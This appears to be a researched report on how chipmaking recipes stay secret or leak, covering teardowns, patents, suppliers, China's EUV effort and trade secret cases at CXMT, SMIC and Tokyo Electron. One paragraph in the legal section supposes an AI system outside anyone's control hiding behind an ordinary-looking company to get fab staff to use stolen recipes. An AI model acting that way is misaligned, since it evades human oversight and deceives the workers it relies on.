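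If the AI found the recipe **through experiments**, the chipmaker has not misappropriated anything and may use it. The chipmaker may also keep the recipe secret, in which case two companies would own the same trade secret. TSMC might still sue, so the chipmaker would need its experimental records. Before using the recipe, it should also check whether TSMC has patented the method.

The chipmaker is equally safe if the AI starts **from a purchased chip**. Its engineers could legally cut open a phone processor, measure the holes and have the AI search for settings that produce the same shape. That would change if the chip were a confidential sample that TSMC had lent to a customer under a contract forbidding such analysis.

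If the information came from a former employee, its legality depends on what that person said. An engineer who tells the AI that TSMC uses a certain pressure has disclosed a secret, even if the engineer remembered the figure and took no documents. An engineer who suggests changing the pressure before the gas flows, because that usually saves time, is probably using ordinary skill. Most real conversations would contain some of both. An AI system that had worked inside TSMC's fab would be a harder case. The law protects an employee's right to use general experience in a new job, but it has no such rule for a model. TSMC's contract with the model's supplier would presumably also forbid reuse of anything the model had learned there.

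If the recipe came from leaked training data, the chipmaker can be liable once it knows or should know about the leak. It could try to avoid liability by repeating the work with a model trained without the leaked data, but it would have to show that its engineers had not steered the new search towards the answer they already knew.

In all four cases an American chipmaker would need to consider export controls before it gave the recipe to a fab in China.

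### Who has reason to obey

A company with customers and property abroad has the most to lose from using stolen trade secrets. American trade secret law can apply to conduct in other countries if an act that furthered it took place in the United States. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), an appeals court applied this rule to a Chinese radio maker's sales outside the United States, because the company had promoted the radios at American trade shows. Intel and Samsung have large American operations, so they would run a serious risk if they used stolen TSMC recipes. With a capable AI, rediscovering the recipes would be safer for them, and possibly not much slower.

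A state can ignore a foreign judgment more easily, especially if it wants the chips for its own armed forces and data centres. Courts can still punish the people who help it, as in South Korea's trials over secrets allegedly passed to the Chinese memory maker CXMT. That makes recruiting people harder and more expensive, but a determined government can protect its agents once they are on its territory. Export controls on machines probably hold such a state back more than any rule about secrets.

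These laws apply to people and organisations, so an AI system outside anyone's control could not be a defendant. But it would need a fab's owners, technicians and suppliers to work with it, and they could face prosecution if they knowingly used stolen recipes. If the system hid behind an ordinary-looking company, many of them would have no reason to know where the recipes came from, and the law would not deter them until somebody told them.

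## What finished chips, publications and suppliers reveal

Anyone can buy a phone and legally cut open its processor. In a *Semiconductor Digest* article from around the time of the 5 nm node, James reported that TechInsights analysed more than 2,000 chips a year and sold most of its findings by subscription. TSMC therefore can't keep the shape and materials of its transistors secret for long after a customer's product goes on sale. The temperatures, gases and timings used to make them are much harder to work out from the chip.

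### How a laboratory takes a chip apart

Analysts first remove the chip from its package. To see the wiring from above, they grind the chip down and photograph each layer as it appears. To see a transistor from the side, they use a beam of ions to cut out a slice a few tens of nanometres thick, thin enough for electrons to pass through. They then combine several instruments, listed in this table. TechInsights includes all but the last in a list of its methods.

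| Method | How it works | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning electron microscopy | Scans an electron beam over a surface | Layout and larger dimensions |
| Transmission electron microscopy | Sends electrons through a thin slice | Shape and thickness of each layer |
| X-ray and energy-loss spectroscopy | Measures the X-rays that atoms give off, or the energy that electrons lose in passing them | Elements in each layer |
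| Secondary ion mass spectrometry | Knocks atoms off the surface and weighs them | Amount of boron or phosphorus at each depth |
| X-ray ptychography | Computes a 3D image from scattered X-rays | Wiring in three dimensions, without atomic detail |

Electron microscopes can resolve single columns of atoms, but they are much worse at judging depth. Karapetyan, Zeltmann and colleagues (2025), in *3D Atomic-Scale Metrology of Strain Relaxation and Roughness in Gate-All-Around (GAA) Transistors*, give the usual limits for detail across the image (d_xy) and in depth (d_z):

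d_xy = 0.61 λ / α and d_z = 2 λ / α²

Here λ is the electron wavelength and α is half the angle, in radians, of the cone in which the electrons converge on the sample. With typical values of 0.00197 nm for λ and 0.03 for α, the limits are 0.04 nm across the image and 4.4 nm in depth. Features one behind another in the slice therefore blur together.

The team, from Cornell University, TSMC and the deposition-machine maker ASM, used a technique called multislice electron ptychography to recover the depth. The microscope records how electrons scatter at each point as the beam moves across the slice. Atoms at different depths shift by different amounts from one recording to the next, much as near and far trees do from a moving train, and software searches for the arrangement of atoms that explains all the recordings. On a prototype gate-all-around transistor, the method resolved details as small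 as 0.049 nm, about a fifth of the distance between neighbouring silicon atoms. Two conventional methods reached only 0.066 and 0.083 nm with twice as many electrons. The whole process takes about two days, including preparing the sample.

### One transistor channel

The prototype came from imec, a Belgian research centre, and has the same general design as TSMC's N2 transistor. To make the channel, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium. It later etches away the silicon-germanium, leaving thin silicon sheets. It then wraps the sheets in insulators and a metal gate.

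The images show a silicon channel about 5 nm thick. The atomic spacing is slightly off within 1.1 nm of each surface, so more than 40% of the silicon is under strain, which affects how easily current flows. The top surface is generally smoother than the bottom one. At some depths, pieces of the channel are missing, leaving gaps the team calls "mouse-bites". The images also show pinholes and patches rich in hafnium, a metal in the insulator. In a flat image, such a patch might be damage from cutting the slice, but the 3D image placed one 10 nm below the cut surface, so it must have formed in the fab.

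A rival who saw the same images would still not know how to avoid the gaps, which could have come from uneven growth, an etch that ran too long or a harsh clean. Karapetyan and colleagues think the difference between the surfaces is consistent with strain roughening the layers and silicon spreading between them, but unlike a rival, they knew how imec had grown the stack. The fab had removed the silicon-germanium from between the sheets, so a rival would have to guess how much germanium it contained, how hot the wafer was during growth, and whether the fab used a gas or a liquid to dissolve it.

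### Why the recipe stays hidden

Temperature is hard to recover because different recipes can leave the same result. Boron atoms, for example, spread through hot silicon while the fab heats the wafer to repair implant damage. How far they spread depends on D × t, where t is the heating time and D is a rate that rises steeply with temperature:

D = D₀ exp(−E / kT)

D₀ and E are constants for boron in silicon, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. If E is about 3.5 electronvolts, a textbook value, one second at 1,050 °C spreads boron as far as about 3.3 seconds at 1,000 °C. An analyst who measures the boron can therefore calculate D × t, but not the time or the temperature separately. Other clues might help, such as how well the crystal has healed, since healing depends on temperature differently. A capable AI could combine many such clues, but some settings leave hardly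 any, such as those for cleaning, because a good clean leaves nothing behind to measure.

The chip also contains no record of how often engineers serviced the etching chamber, and little evidence of yield. Every chip on sale has passed its tests, so a buyer cannot tell whether 90% or 20% of the other chips on its wafer failed. TechInsights' 50–60% figure for Samsung's 2 nm yield therefore can't come from a teardown alone.

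A company with its own fab can still use a rival's chip as a target. The engineers in Kanarik and colleagues' etching experiment knew the shape of the hole they had to etch, and a teardown supplies hundreds of such shapes. An AI could compare them with cross-sections of its own test wafers after every run. But it would have no target for the intermediate stages that later steps erased, and much of the difficulty of process integration lies in those stages.

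### Rebuilding the order of the steps

TechInsights also tries to reconstruct the sequence of steps used to make a chip. Its best-known subjects come from SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has no EUV scanners and prints its finest patterns in several exposures with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow (Full) Analysis* covers SMIC's 7 nm process, N+2, and includes a software model that rebuilds the chip in three dimensions. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* covers the complete set of lithography masks for the newer N+3 process. A model like the one for N+2 can show that a sequence of steps would produce the observed structure, but not that SMIC used that sequence, and it omits most of the settings.

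Teardowns take time. TechInsights published its analysis of one chip's structure and materials, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026), in March and the process flow in late August, according to its list of releases. Waiting for a chip to cut open can take even longer. TSMC began making 2 nm chips in volume in late 2025, and VietNamNet expected the iPhone 18 to be the first device to use them. Apple announced the phone's processor, the A20 Pro, on 9 September 2026, according to Electronics For You's *Apple A20 Pro Brings 2nm Process Technology To Phones*. A rival that relied on teardowns would have started most of a year after TSMC began volume production, and years after TSMC chose the design.

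SMIC may be an example of a company catching up by studying its competitors' chips. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that SMIC's N+2 process is "said to be a close copy" of TSMC's 7 nm process, but does not name a source for the claim. Even an exact match in dimensions would not show how SMIC arrived at them. SMIC could have measured TSMC's chips, hired people who had worked on them, or reached similar dimensions because it faced the same physical limits.

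N+3 is better evidence of SMIC's own ability, because TSMC and Samsung used EUV at 5 nm, so SMIC had no DUV-only process of that class to copy. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found N+3 significantly less dense than commercial 5 nm processes but denser than N+2. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei had fitted an extra processor core, more graphics cores and larger caches into almost the same area as in the previous chip. SMIC's engineers evidently went beyond the process they had supposedly copied, though neither teardown can show how many chips they had to discard.

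### What patents and papers disclose

A patent has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out, but it doesn't have to reveal the settings used in production. Companies prefer to claim wide ranges, because a rival could easily work outside a narrow one. For example, a patent might cover growing a film between 400 and 700 °C and describe several variants that the company never used.

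Such ranges can still save a lot of searching. Suppose a recipe has ten settings and 10 trillion possible combinations, and a patent correctly rules out two-thirds of the range for each setting. That leaves about 170 million combinations (10 trillion / 3^10), almost 60,000 times fewer. But engineers typically test only about a hundred, so they still depend on judgement or a good model of the physics.

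Conference papers tend to give results and leave out methods. TSMC engineers presented a paper on the N2 process at the International Electron Devices Meeting in December 2024. They reported chips up to 15% faster than at 3 nm, or using up to 30% less power at the same speed, and a memory density of about 38 million bits per square millimetre. They did not give even the basic spacing of the gates and wires, or the manufacturing recipe. The paper mainly helped rivals by confirming what a gate-all-around process could achieve, about two years before the first iPhone that used one went on sale.

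Karapetyan and colleagues published far more detail, down to the positions of individual atoms. Two of them work for TSMC, but the transistors they measured were imec test structures still under development. A company risks less by publishing a new way to measure someone else's prototype than by publishing the defects in its own product. A capable AI could read all the public literature and notice connections that no human team has had time to find, but it could not read the numbers that companies left out or the failures they never wrote up.

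### What suppliers carry between customers

Makers of etching and deposition machines run test wafers in their own laboratories and normally give the chipmaker a baseline recipe to adapt to its product. They also send engineers to install the machine and bring it up to standard. A newcomer with enough money therefore buys some know-how with its equipment. However, the baseline recipe covers only one step or a short series of steps, and neither side publishes how close it comes to a finished leading-edge recipe. Only the chipmaker knows how those steps affect the hundreds that follow.

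Supply contracts usually forbid an equipment maker to give one customer's recipe to another, but they cannot easily stop its engineers from learning general lessons, which the company can build into the next model of the machine. Equipment makers can also learn from teardowns. TechInsights sells them analyses of process flows, partly to help them choose recipe settings.

The difference between a general lesson and a customer's secret has been at issue in at least one criminal case. In 2010 South Korean prosecutors charged employees of Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, over the alleged leak of Samsung's memory-chip technology, some of it to Samsung's rival Hynix. Samsung and Applied Materials settled their dispute later that year. A supplier's staff work inside competing fabs, so they can learn things that an outside analyst with a microscope cannot.

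Competitors sometimes openly share the cost of a supplier's know-how. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to give ASML €1.38 billion for research over five years, and paid another €3.85 billion for a non-voting 23% stake, according to Lidovky.cz's *Čína staví vlastní litografy, bez nichž nevznikne žádný čip*. All three can now buy the resulting EUV scanners, and a fault that one of them finds can lead to a better machine for the others. Chipmakers and suppliers also share know-how earlier in the process, when they work on prototypes together at research centres such as imec. ASM, for example, makes machines that grow films like those in the imec transistor, so its engineers can directly use what they learned there about rough surfaces.

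A rival such as Intel already has all of this help. Export controls deny much of it to Chinese fabs, which lose the supplier's engineers along with the machines. China has responded by building the machines itself.

### China's copy of an EUV scanner

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV scanner in early 2025. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made any working chips. The account comes from anonymous sources, mainly two people with knowledge of the project, and the Chinese authorities did not comment. According to Asia Times, the state-aligned *Global Times* attacked Reuters for relying on unnamed sources but did not deny that the laboratory existed.

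The laboratory recruited Chinese-born engineers and scientists who had recently retired from ASML. They worked under false names, even with former colleagues they recognised. A wider national campaign to attract chip experts from abroad offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinates the companies and research institutes involved, which have thousands of engineers working on the project.

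About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and put them back together. A camera films each desk to document the work, and anyone who reassembles a component gets a bonus. The project takes parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the real buyer. It also uses export-restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, the sources said. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was unaware of such reports.

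The optics are the prototype's main weakness. An EUV scanner fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that emits EUV light. Mirrors have to focus the light because ordinary lenses absorb it, and the German company Zeiss takes months to make ASML's mirrors. A Chinese optics institute got the light through the prototype's optical system in early 2025, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. An engineer with a Zeiss mirror could measure its shape and identify its coatings without being able to make another. Making one requires extremely accurate polishing and measuring machines and people who know how to use them, so a lack of machines and tacit knowledge is an obstacle here, as well as secrecy.

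*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general limit on copying machines. Access to a scanner can speed up learning about its components and reveal how the designers arranged them, but according to the paper it does not provide ASML's experience of making the whole system work, supplier relationships or ability to maintain the machines. The Shenzhen project fits this fairly well, since the team could rebuild components and generate light before it could print chips.

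Gilli and colleagues wrote in response to an American suspicion that China had obtained an EUV machine. The US Department of Commerce raised the suspicion with ASML in June 2026. ASML denied it, and neither side had published evidence for it by the time Gilli and colleagues wrote. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that the story met with ridicule at the time. ASML later supplied a list of 314 working EUV scanners and 26 retired ones, with none in mainland China, as 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026) reports. The list is ASML's own, and because it counts whole machines, it is compatible with the Reuters report that the prototype contains second-hand parts.

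### How far the project had got by late 2026

Published reports do not show that the prototype has made a working chip. In July 2026, Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* still described it as years from production. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

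More is public about China's other EUV projects, which are developing light sources. In October, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed one that produced just over 15 watts. The company is three to five years from mass production and still has to improve the source's power and stability, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. Tom's Hardware, in *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, suspects that Langdao measured the power at the plasma, whereas ASML measures it after a mirror has collected the light, which gives a lower figure. Langdao's own numbers support this, since its claimed 1,000-watt laser and efficiency above 2% would produce about 20 watts at the plasma, before any losses.

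Asia Times reports that a team at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, compared with almost 600 for ASML. If printing speed depended only on the power of the light, a scanner that prints 230 wafers an hour at 600 watts would print 38 at 100 watts and 6 at 15 watts. At 30 to 35 exposures per finished wafer, 38 an hour is roughly 800 to 900 finished wafers a month. A company could not compete at that rate, but a state might accept it for its most important chips. Low power may therefore be a smaller obstacle for a state than the optics or keeping the machine accurate for weeks at a time. However, Harbin's design is hard to scale up, and manufacturers usually use such sources for inspection and testing rather than printing chips.

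Forecasts of when China will have a complete machine differ widely. The earliest are the Chinese government's target and estimates from people close to the project. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within ten years, and that one of them thinks the announcements may be meant to pressure Washington to relax its export controls. The longest estimate, reported in *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools* (Kyriasoglou and Engle), comes from an executive at Zeiss, which has a commercial interest in the outcome.

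| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, via Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, via Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, via Lidovky.cz | Pre-commercial EUV | By 2030 |
| UBS analysts, via Kyriasoglou and Engle | Domestic EUV technology | 2036 or later |
| Frank Rohmund of Zeiss, via Kyriasoglou and Engle | EUV lithography machines | About 2041 |

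Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. A machine that makes a few working chips in 2030 could still be ten years from one that a factory can rely on. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with its EUV machines did not reach the market until 2019. China should need less time because it knows the approach works and can study finished machines. Jeff Koch, an analyst at SemiAnalysis who used to work for ASML, told Reuters that China's success was "just a question of timeline".

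China's DUV programme gives some support to both sides. Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean EUV specialist, told Jo that China had announced a DUV machine years ago but that he had not yet heard of it being used in mass production. Potkin's source, however, said in July that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing a more advanced type, immersion DUV, though the machines need more testing and are far behind ASML's. Potkin also cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that the manufacturer planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Lidovky.cz dates this generation of machines to around 2005, which would put China about 20 years behind.

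### Reverse engineering or hired expertise

The Shenzhen project used both, and the sources told Reuters that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The graduates could record how a part fits together, but a veteran could tell them why ASML had made it that way, which tolerances mattered and what had gone wrong with earlier versions. The British laser builders Collins studied needed similar contact with someone who had already succeeded. If the veterans passed on ASML's secrets, that part of the work was not lawful reverse engineering.

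Reuters links the recruitment campaign to Lin Nan, who once headed ASML's light-source technology. His team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, though Asia Times found no public evidence that he works with the Shenzhen laboratory. The team also published a paper describing a source that converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light, compared with a commercial standard of 5.5%. The source uses a solid-state laser instead of the carbon dioxide laser in ASML's machines. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times attributes that choice to China's existing strength in solid-state lasers and to the patents on ASML's approach. An experienced engineer can evidently help develop a different technology as well as copy the existing one.

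A capable AI might replace part of the veterans' contribution. It could calculate which tolerances matter from the physics of the machine, and study the films of the graduates at work and the measurements of every part they handled. It would know less about the faults that ASML found and fixed during the 18 years between its first prototype and the first commercial chips, because the faults are harder to infer from a finished machine than the fixes are. To find those faults itself, it would have to build machines and run them until they failed.

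## What departing staff and stolen documents have delivered

The Shenzhen laboratory had both former ASML engineers and ASML parts, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A criminal case in South Korea comes closer to separating what engineers contribute from what documents contribute. Prosecutors there say that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese memory maker, first tried to rebuild a Samsung process from what engineers it had hired could remember, and obtained the written recipe only after that attempt fell short.

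### Samsung's recipe in Hefei

CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. In 2016, Samsung became the first company to sell 18 nm DRAM. It had spent five years and about 1.6 trillion won ($1.2 billion) developing the process, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Are Samsung, CXMT headed for an international legal showdown over chip secrets?* Korean reports often call this technology "10-nanometre-class", a label that covers everything from 10 to 19 nm.

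CXMT started in Hefei, China, in June 2016, with 14.4 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) from a city investment company. It hired a former Samsung department head, surnamed Kim, to lead development. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* relays a Korean report on leaked court documents, in which prosecutors describe a plan called Project Hefei. Under the plan, CXMT would get Samsung's recipe by September 2016 and key engineers by October, finish development in July 2017, and start making 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018.

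According to prosecutors, the former Samsung engineers pooled their memories of the 18 nm process in August 2016 but could not recall enough. They were probably trying to write the process down. Tom's Hardware describes this as an attempt to make wafers, but the company was two months old and had no laboratory, so it is unlikely to have processed any.

The recipe followed in September, when a Samsung process engineer surnamed Park allegedly copied it by hand onto 12 pages of notes. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Blackmail, poaching and theft*, the original lists some 600 steps in order, with the operating conditions and the make and model of the machine for each. At about 50 steps a page, Park's notes would have had room for the settings but hardly any for the reasons behind them. CXMT then prepared its own version and gave it to its specialists, many of them from Samsung. Prosecutors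 say these specialists should have recognised the source, because the document still contained notation that only Samsung used.

CXMT apparently wanted more than the 12 pages. A former Samsung employee surnamed Jeon, who managed equipment investment at CXMT, told investigators that between October and December 2016 CXMT's chief executive, David Wang, demanded all the Samsung recipes and equipment information the Korean staff had and threatened to report them to the Korean government if they refused. Prosecutors also say that CXMT later obtained SK hynix technology through a supplier that employed former staff of SK hynix, the other large Korean memory maker, and received valuable equipment orders in return.

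Courts have confirmed only part of this story:

| Claim | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jeon leaked Samsung's 18 nm technology and used it at CXMT | Convicted; five years in prison, reduced from seven on appeal |
| Kim, head of CXMT's first development phase, broke Korea's laws on industrial secrets | Convicted; six years and four months in prison, and a fine of 200 million won |
| CXMT's leaders demanded Samsung's recipes and never intended to do their own research | Jeon's testimony |
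| Engineers tried to rebuild the process from memory; Project Hefei set the dates | Prosecutors' account |
| Park copied the recipe | Allegation; Park is the subject of an Interpol Red Notice, a request to police worldwide to find a suspect |
| Yang, head of the second development phase, and the leaders of eight process teams were involved in the leaks | Trials under way |

Some reports say that Jeon copied the notes, but the two most recent ones from Korea JoongAng Daily say Park did. Jeon's testimony also needs some caution, because a defendant seeking leniency benefits from telling prosecutors what they want to hear. Jeon denied the charges throughout the first trial and admitted them only on appeal, where the judges counted the testimony about CXMT as a reason for leniency. But Jeon had worked at Samsung for 28 years and at CXMT almost since it was founded, and so was well placed to know.

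### Was CXMT fast or slow?

CXMT began volume production in 2019 with an older and easier 22 nm-class process. It did not mass-produce 18 nm-class memory until 2023, five years later than planned and about seven years after it allegedly got the recipe. Samsung had developed the process in five years without anyone else's recipe.

The four years from 2019 to 2023 are the most informative. By then CXMT had a working fab, experienced engineers and, if the prosecutors are right, the recipe for the node it was trying to reach. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM* says established companies normally need three to five years to take a node from device development to good yields, so CXMT's four years were about normal. This supports Wang and others who think process knowledge takes practice, although a young company without the recipe might have needed longer.

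CXMT's start looks much faster. Tom's Hardware estimates that a newcomer would need around five years to develop its first process from scratch, and getting a memory fab running takes two to four years even without the research. CXMT was selling chips about three years after it was founded. If it could have built the fab while developing the process, the hired engineers and the documents together may have saved it about two years. Jacobs reports in *Ten former Samsung employees charged over DRAM technology leak to China* that prosecutors go further, calling CXMT's 2023 production "difficult to explain" without access to Samsung's process.

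Several other factors complicate both readings:

- **No fab at the start.** Construction and equipment deliveries could account for most of the three years before the first chip, however much the engineers knew.
- **A different first node.** Nobody has shown publicly whether the 22 nm-class process drew on Samsung's recipe at all. CXMT claimed in 2019 that it had designed its first chips in-house. It has also said that it built on technology from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, which would be a lawful source of documents.
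- **Export controls.** The American rules of October 2022 also restricted equipment for making DRAM at 18 nm and below. They may have slowed the end of CXMT's work on that node, but not the first three years of it.
- **Patient money.** Hefei kept investing for ten years, while CXMT went nearly a decade without an annual profit. A private company with the same documents might have run out of money before 2023.

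CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. Its market share rose from an estimated 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 10% a year later. That is impressive for a company that began without a laboratory, but the ranking is weak evidence of how good its technology is, since CXMT had only three large competitors and AI companies were buying all the memory they could get. *China's CXMT pushes into next-gen DRAM, but can it compete on cost?* (Jie, 2026) reports that CXMT plans to introduce a new generation of server memory by the end of the year, but questions whether it can match its rivals' costs.

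High-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI processors use, is a better measure of the remaining gap. CXMT has supplied samples of one type, HBM3E, to Chinese chip designers, while Samsung and SK hynix are starting production of its successor, HBM4. Samples are still some way from volume production, but CXMT seems to be less far behind than in 2023, when it reached a node Samsung had introduced seven years earlier. Either its own engineers have learned quickly or it has continued to receive help, and the trials still under way may show which.

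The failed attempt to rebuild the process from memory shows that secrecy protected Samsung. The recruits had the experience that is decisive on the tacit-knowledge view, but they lacked thousands of settings that Samsung had written down and kept from outsiders. They had only a few weeks to try, though, and might have found settings of their own with a fab and a few years.

CXMT never tried using the recipe without the engineers, who could read Samsung's notation, guess what a terse entry meant and recognise a wafer that had gone wrong in a familiar way. The case therefore cannot show how far the 12 pages would take a capable AI that had never worked in a fab.

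### When the machines stop coming

Another Chinese memory project failed because it lacked equipment. Fujian Jinhua, also founded in 2016, planned to make DRAM with a process that the Taiwanese foundry UMC was developing for it. The American memory maker Micron accused both companies of using its secrets, and UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. By then the secrets were of little use to Jinhua, because the United States had cut it off from American suppliers in October 2018. The suppliers' engineers left the unfinished production line, and Jinhua's plans for volume production collapsed.

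An American judge acquitted Jinhua itself in 2024, so its case is weak evidence about what stolen documents can do. It is stronger evidence that a chipmaker depends on its equipment suppliers, because Jinhua had a building, government money and an experienced foundry as its partner but could not finish its production line without them. CXMT had installed much of its equipment before American restrictions reached its most advanced memory, which may explain more of the difference between the two companies than Samsung's notes do.

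### Liang Mong-song's two moves

Liang Mong-song carried his knowledge from one company to another. No court has established that he also brought a stolen recipe like the one in the CXMT case. He studied under Chenming Hu, the Berkeley professor behind the FinFET, and spent about 17 years at TSMC, where he became a senior research director. He left in 2009, taught in South Korea and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued him, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from disclosing TSMC's secrets and from working for Samsung until the end of that year.

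The ruling came too late to stop Samsung from benefiting. Samsung had begun volume production of 14 nm FinFET chips early in 2015, some months before TSMC did so with its comparable 16 nm process. Many people in Taiwan credit Liang with Samsung's sudden advance, although Samsung had already been developing transistors with IBM for years and had thousands of engineers of its own. Liang may have contributed most by knowing which approaches had already failed at TSMC, which would have saved Samsung months of experiments even if he brought no documents with him.

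SMIC had already had access to TSMC's secrets when Liang became its co-chief executive in 2017. In 2009 a California jury found that SMIC had misappropriated them, and SMIC agreed to pay TSMC $200 million and give it a stake in the company. The secrets had not made SMIC a serious rival. In 2017 its best process in production was still 28 nm, which TSMC had introduced in 2011.

SMIC moved faster after Liang arrived. It started volume production at 14 nm in late 2019, and TechInsights found a 7 nm-class SMIC chip on the market in 2022. In a December 2020 resignation letter, which he did not act on, Liang claimed that he and more than 2,000 engineers had done in about three years what would normally take ten or more, though he had every reason to praise his own work. SMIC still took about three years to get from 14 nm to 7 nm, about as long as TSMC had taken between its equivalent nodes. SMIC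 had the advantage of knowing the steps were possible, while TSMC had been developing some of the most advanced processes in the world.

His career suggests that an experienced leader can be more useful than a collection of documents, but it doesn't show how much one person contributed, because SMIC had other help. Other engineers from Taiwan joined in the same years, the Chinese government increased its funding, and Huawei became a committed customer after American sanctions ended its access to TSMC. At first, SMIC could also buy most of the machines it needed, though not EUV scanners.

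### How far SMIC has got

SMIC's newest process known from teardowns is N+3, which it uses for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí* reports that SemiAnalysis measured wires whose centres are as little as 32.5 nm apart. The same distance is 36 nm in an Intel processor made on 18A, so SMIC is ahead on this one measure, although 18A is more advanced overall.

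Without EUV, SMIC apparently has to expose the finest layers at least four times with different masks, so each wafer spends at least four times as long in a scanner for those layers. Each extra exposure is also another chance to misalign the pattern. The transistors are less advanced than the wires above them. SemiAnalysis estimates about 113 million per square millimetre, slightly more than on TSMC's 6 nm process, which dates from 2020.

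In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) calls N+3 a 7 nm-class process and says the Kirin 9030 is significantly less efficient than foreign competitors. Huawei says its later chip, the Kirin 9050, is in mass production. In Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), the company claims a 53.5% increase in transistor density, which it attributes to a new chip architecture called LogicFolding. The state-owned newspaper doesn't name the manufacturer or the node, so the increase may come more from Huawei's design than from a new SMIC process.

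SMIC does not publish yields, and no reliable public figure exists for N+3. The best-known estimate is for an older process. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that close to 40% of Huawei's newest Ascend AI processors worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. The yields reported for TSMC and Intel are higher, but Ascend chips are large, which lowers the yield on any process.

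If the report is right, SMIC doubled its yield in about a year, and TSMC's documents would have been only a partial guide. SMIC's engineers could have used TSMC's 7 nm process as a target, but they could not have learned much from it about faults in their own machines. They had to find those by running wafers.

### TSMC's 2 nm files at Tokyo Electron

The best-documented theft from TSMC benefited a supplier rather than a rival chipmaker. Chen Li-ming had been a yield engineer at TSMC before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, the local branch of Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment. Between August 2023 and June 2025, he obtained confidential files from engineers still at TSMC. According to the indictment, as reported by Taipei Times, Tokyo Electron used the files to review and improve its etching machines so that it could win orders for TSMC's 2 nm process.

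Besides etching equipment, the files covered the 2 nm process and experimental results, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). One engineer also supplied files on TSMC's even newer 14-ångström (1.4 nm) process. 聯合新聞網 gives the correct unit, while Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* mistakenly says 14 nm. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that investigators found TSMC's manufacturing secrets, including some on chemical processes, still in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage.

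All the sentences became final in 2026:

| Defendant | Role | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Asked former colleagues for the files | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer; supplied the 14-ångström files | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer; supplied files | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer; supplied files | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan manager; deleted evidence | 10 months, suspended |
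| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Failed to supervise its employee | NT$150 million fine (about $4.8 million), suspended if it pays NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury |

Chen Wei-chieh was the only one of the four engineers who denied the charges and the only one TSMC did not forgive. The court said his leak seriously affected TSMC's ability to keep its lead in the most advanced processes. But according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026), TSMC says that Tokyo Electron Taiwan is not a competitor and that the secrets did not reach any third party. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that anyone else had received them.

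These files were immediately useful because Tokyo Electron already had nearly everything else it needed. It builds etching machines, employs people who understand plasmas and can run test wafers in its own laboratories. It mainly lacked information about what TSMC needed from the machine and how well earlier settings had worked. It also didn't have to make the other steps of the 2 nm process work together, since TSMC would do that. The case shows how someone used stolen process data, but the reports contain no information on whether Tokyo Electron's machines improved.

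The experimental results may have been the most valuable part. Unlike a finished recipe, they can show which combinations of settings failed and how the outcome varied with the settings. An equipment maker could use them to predict how its machine would behave under settings TSMC had never tried.

### Documents meant for China

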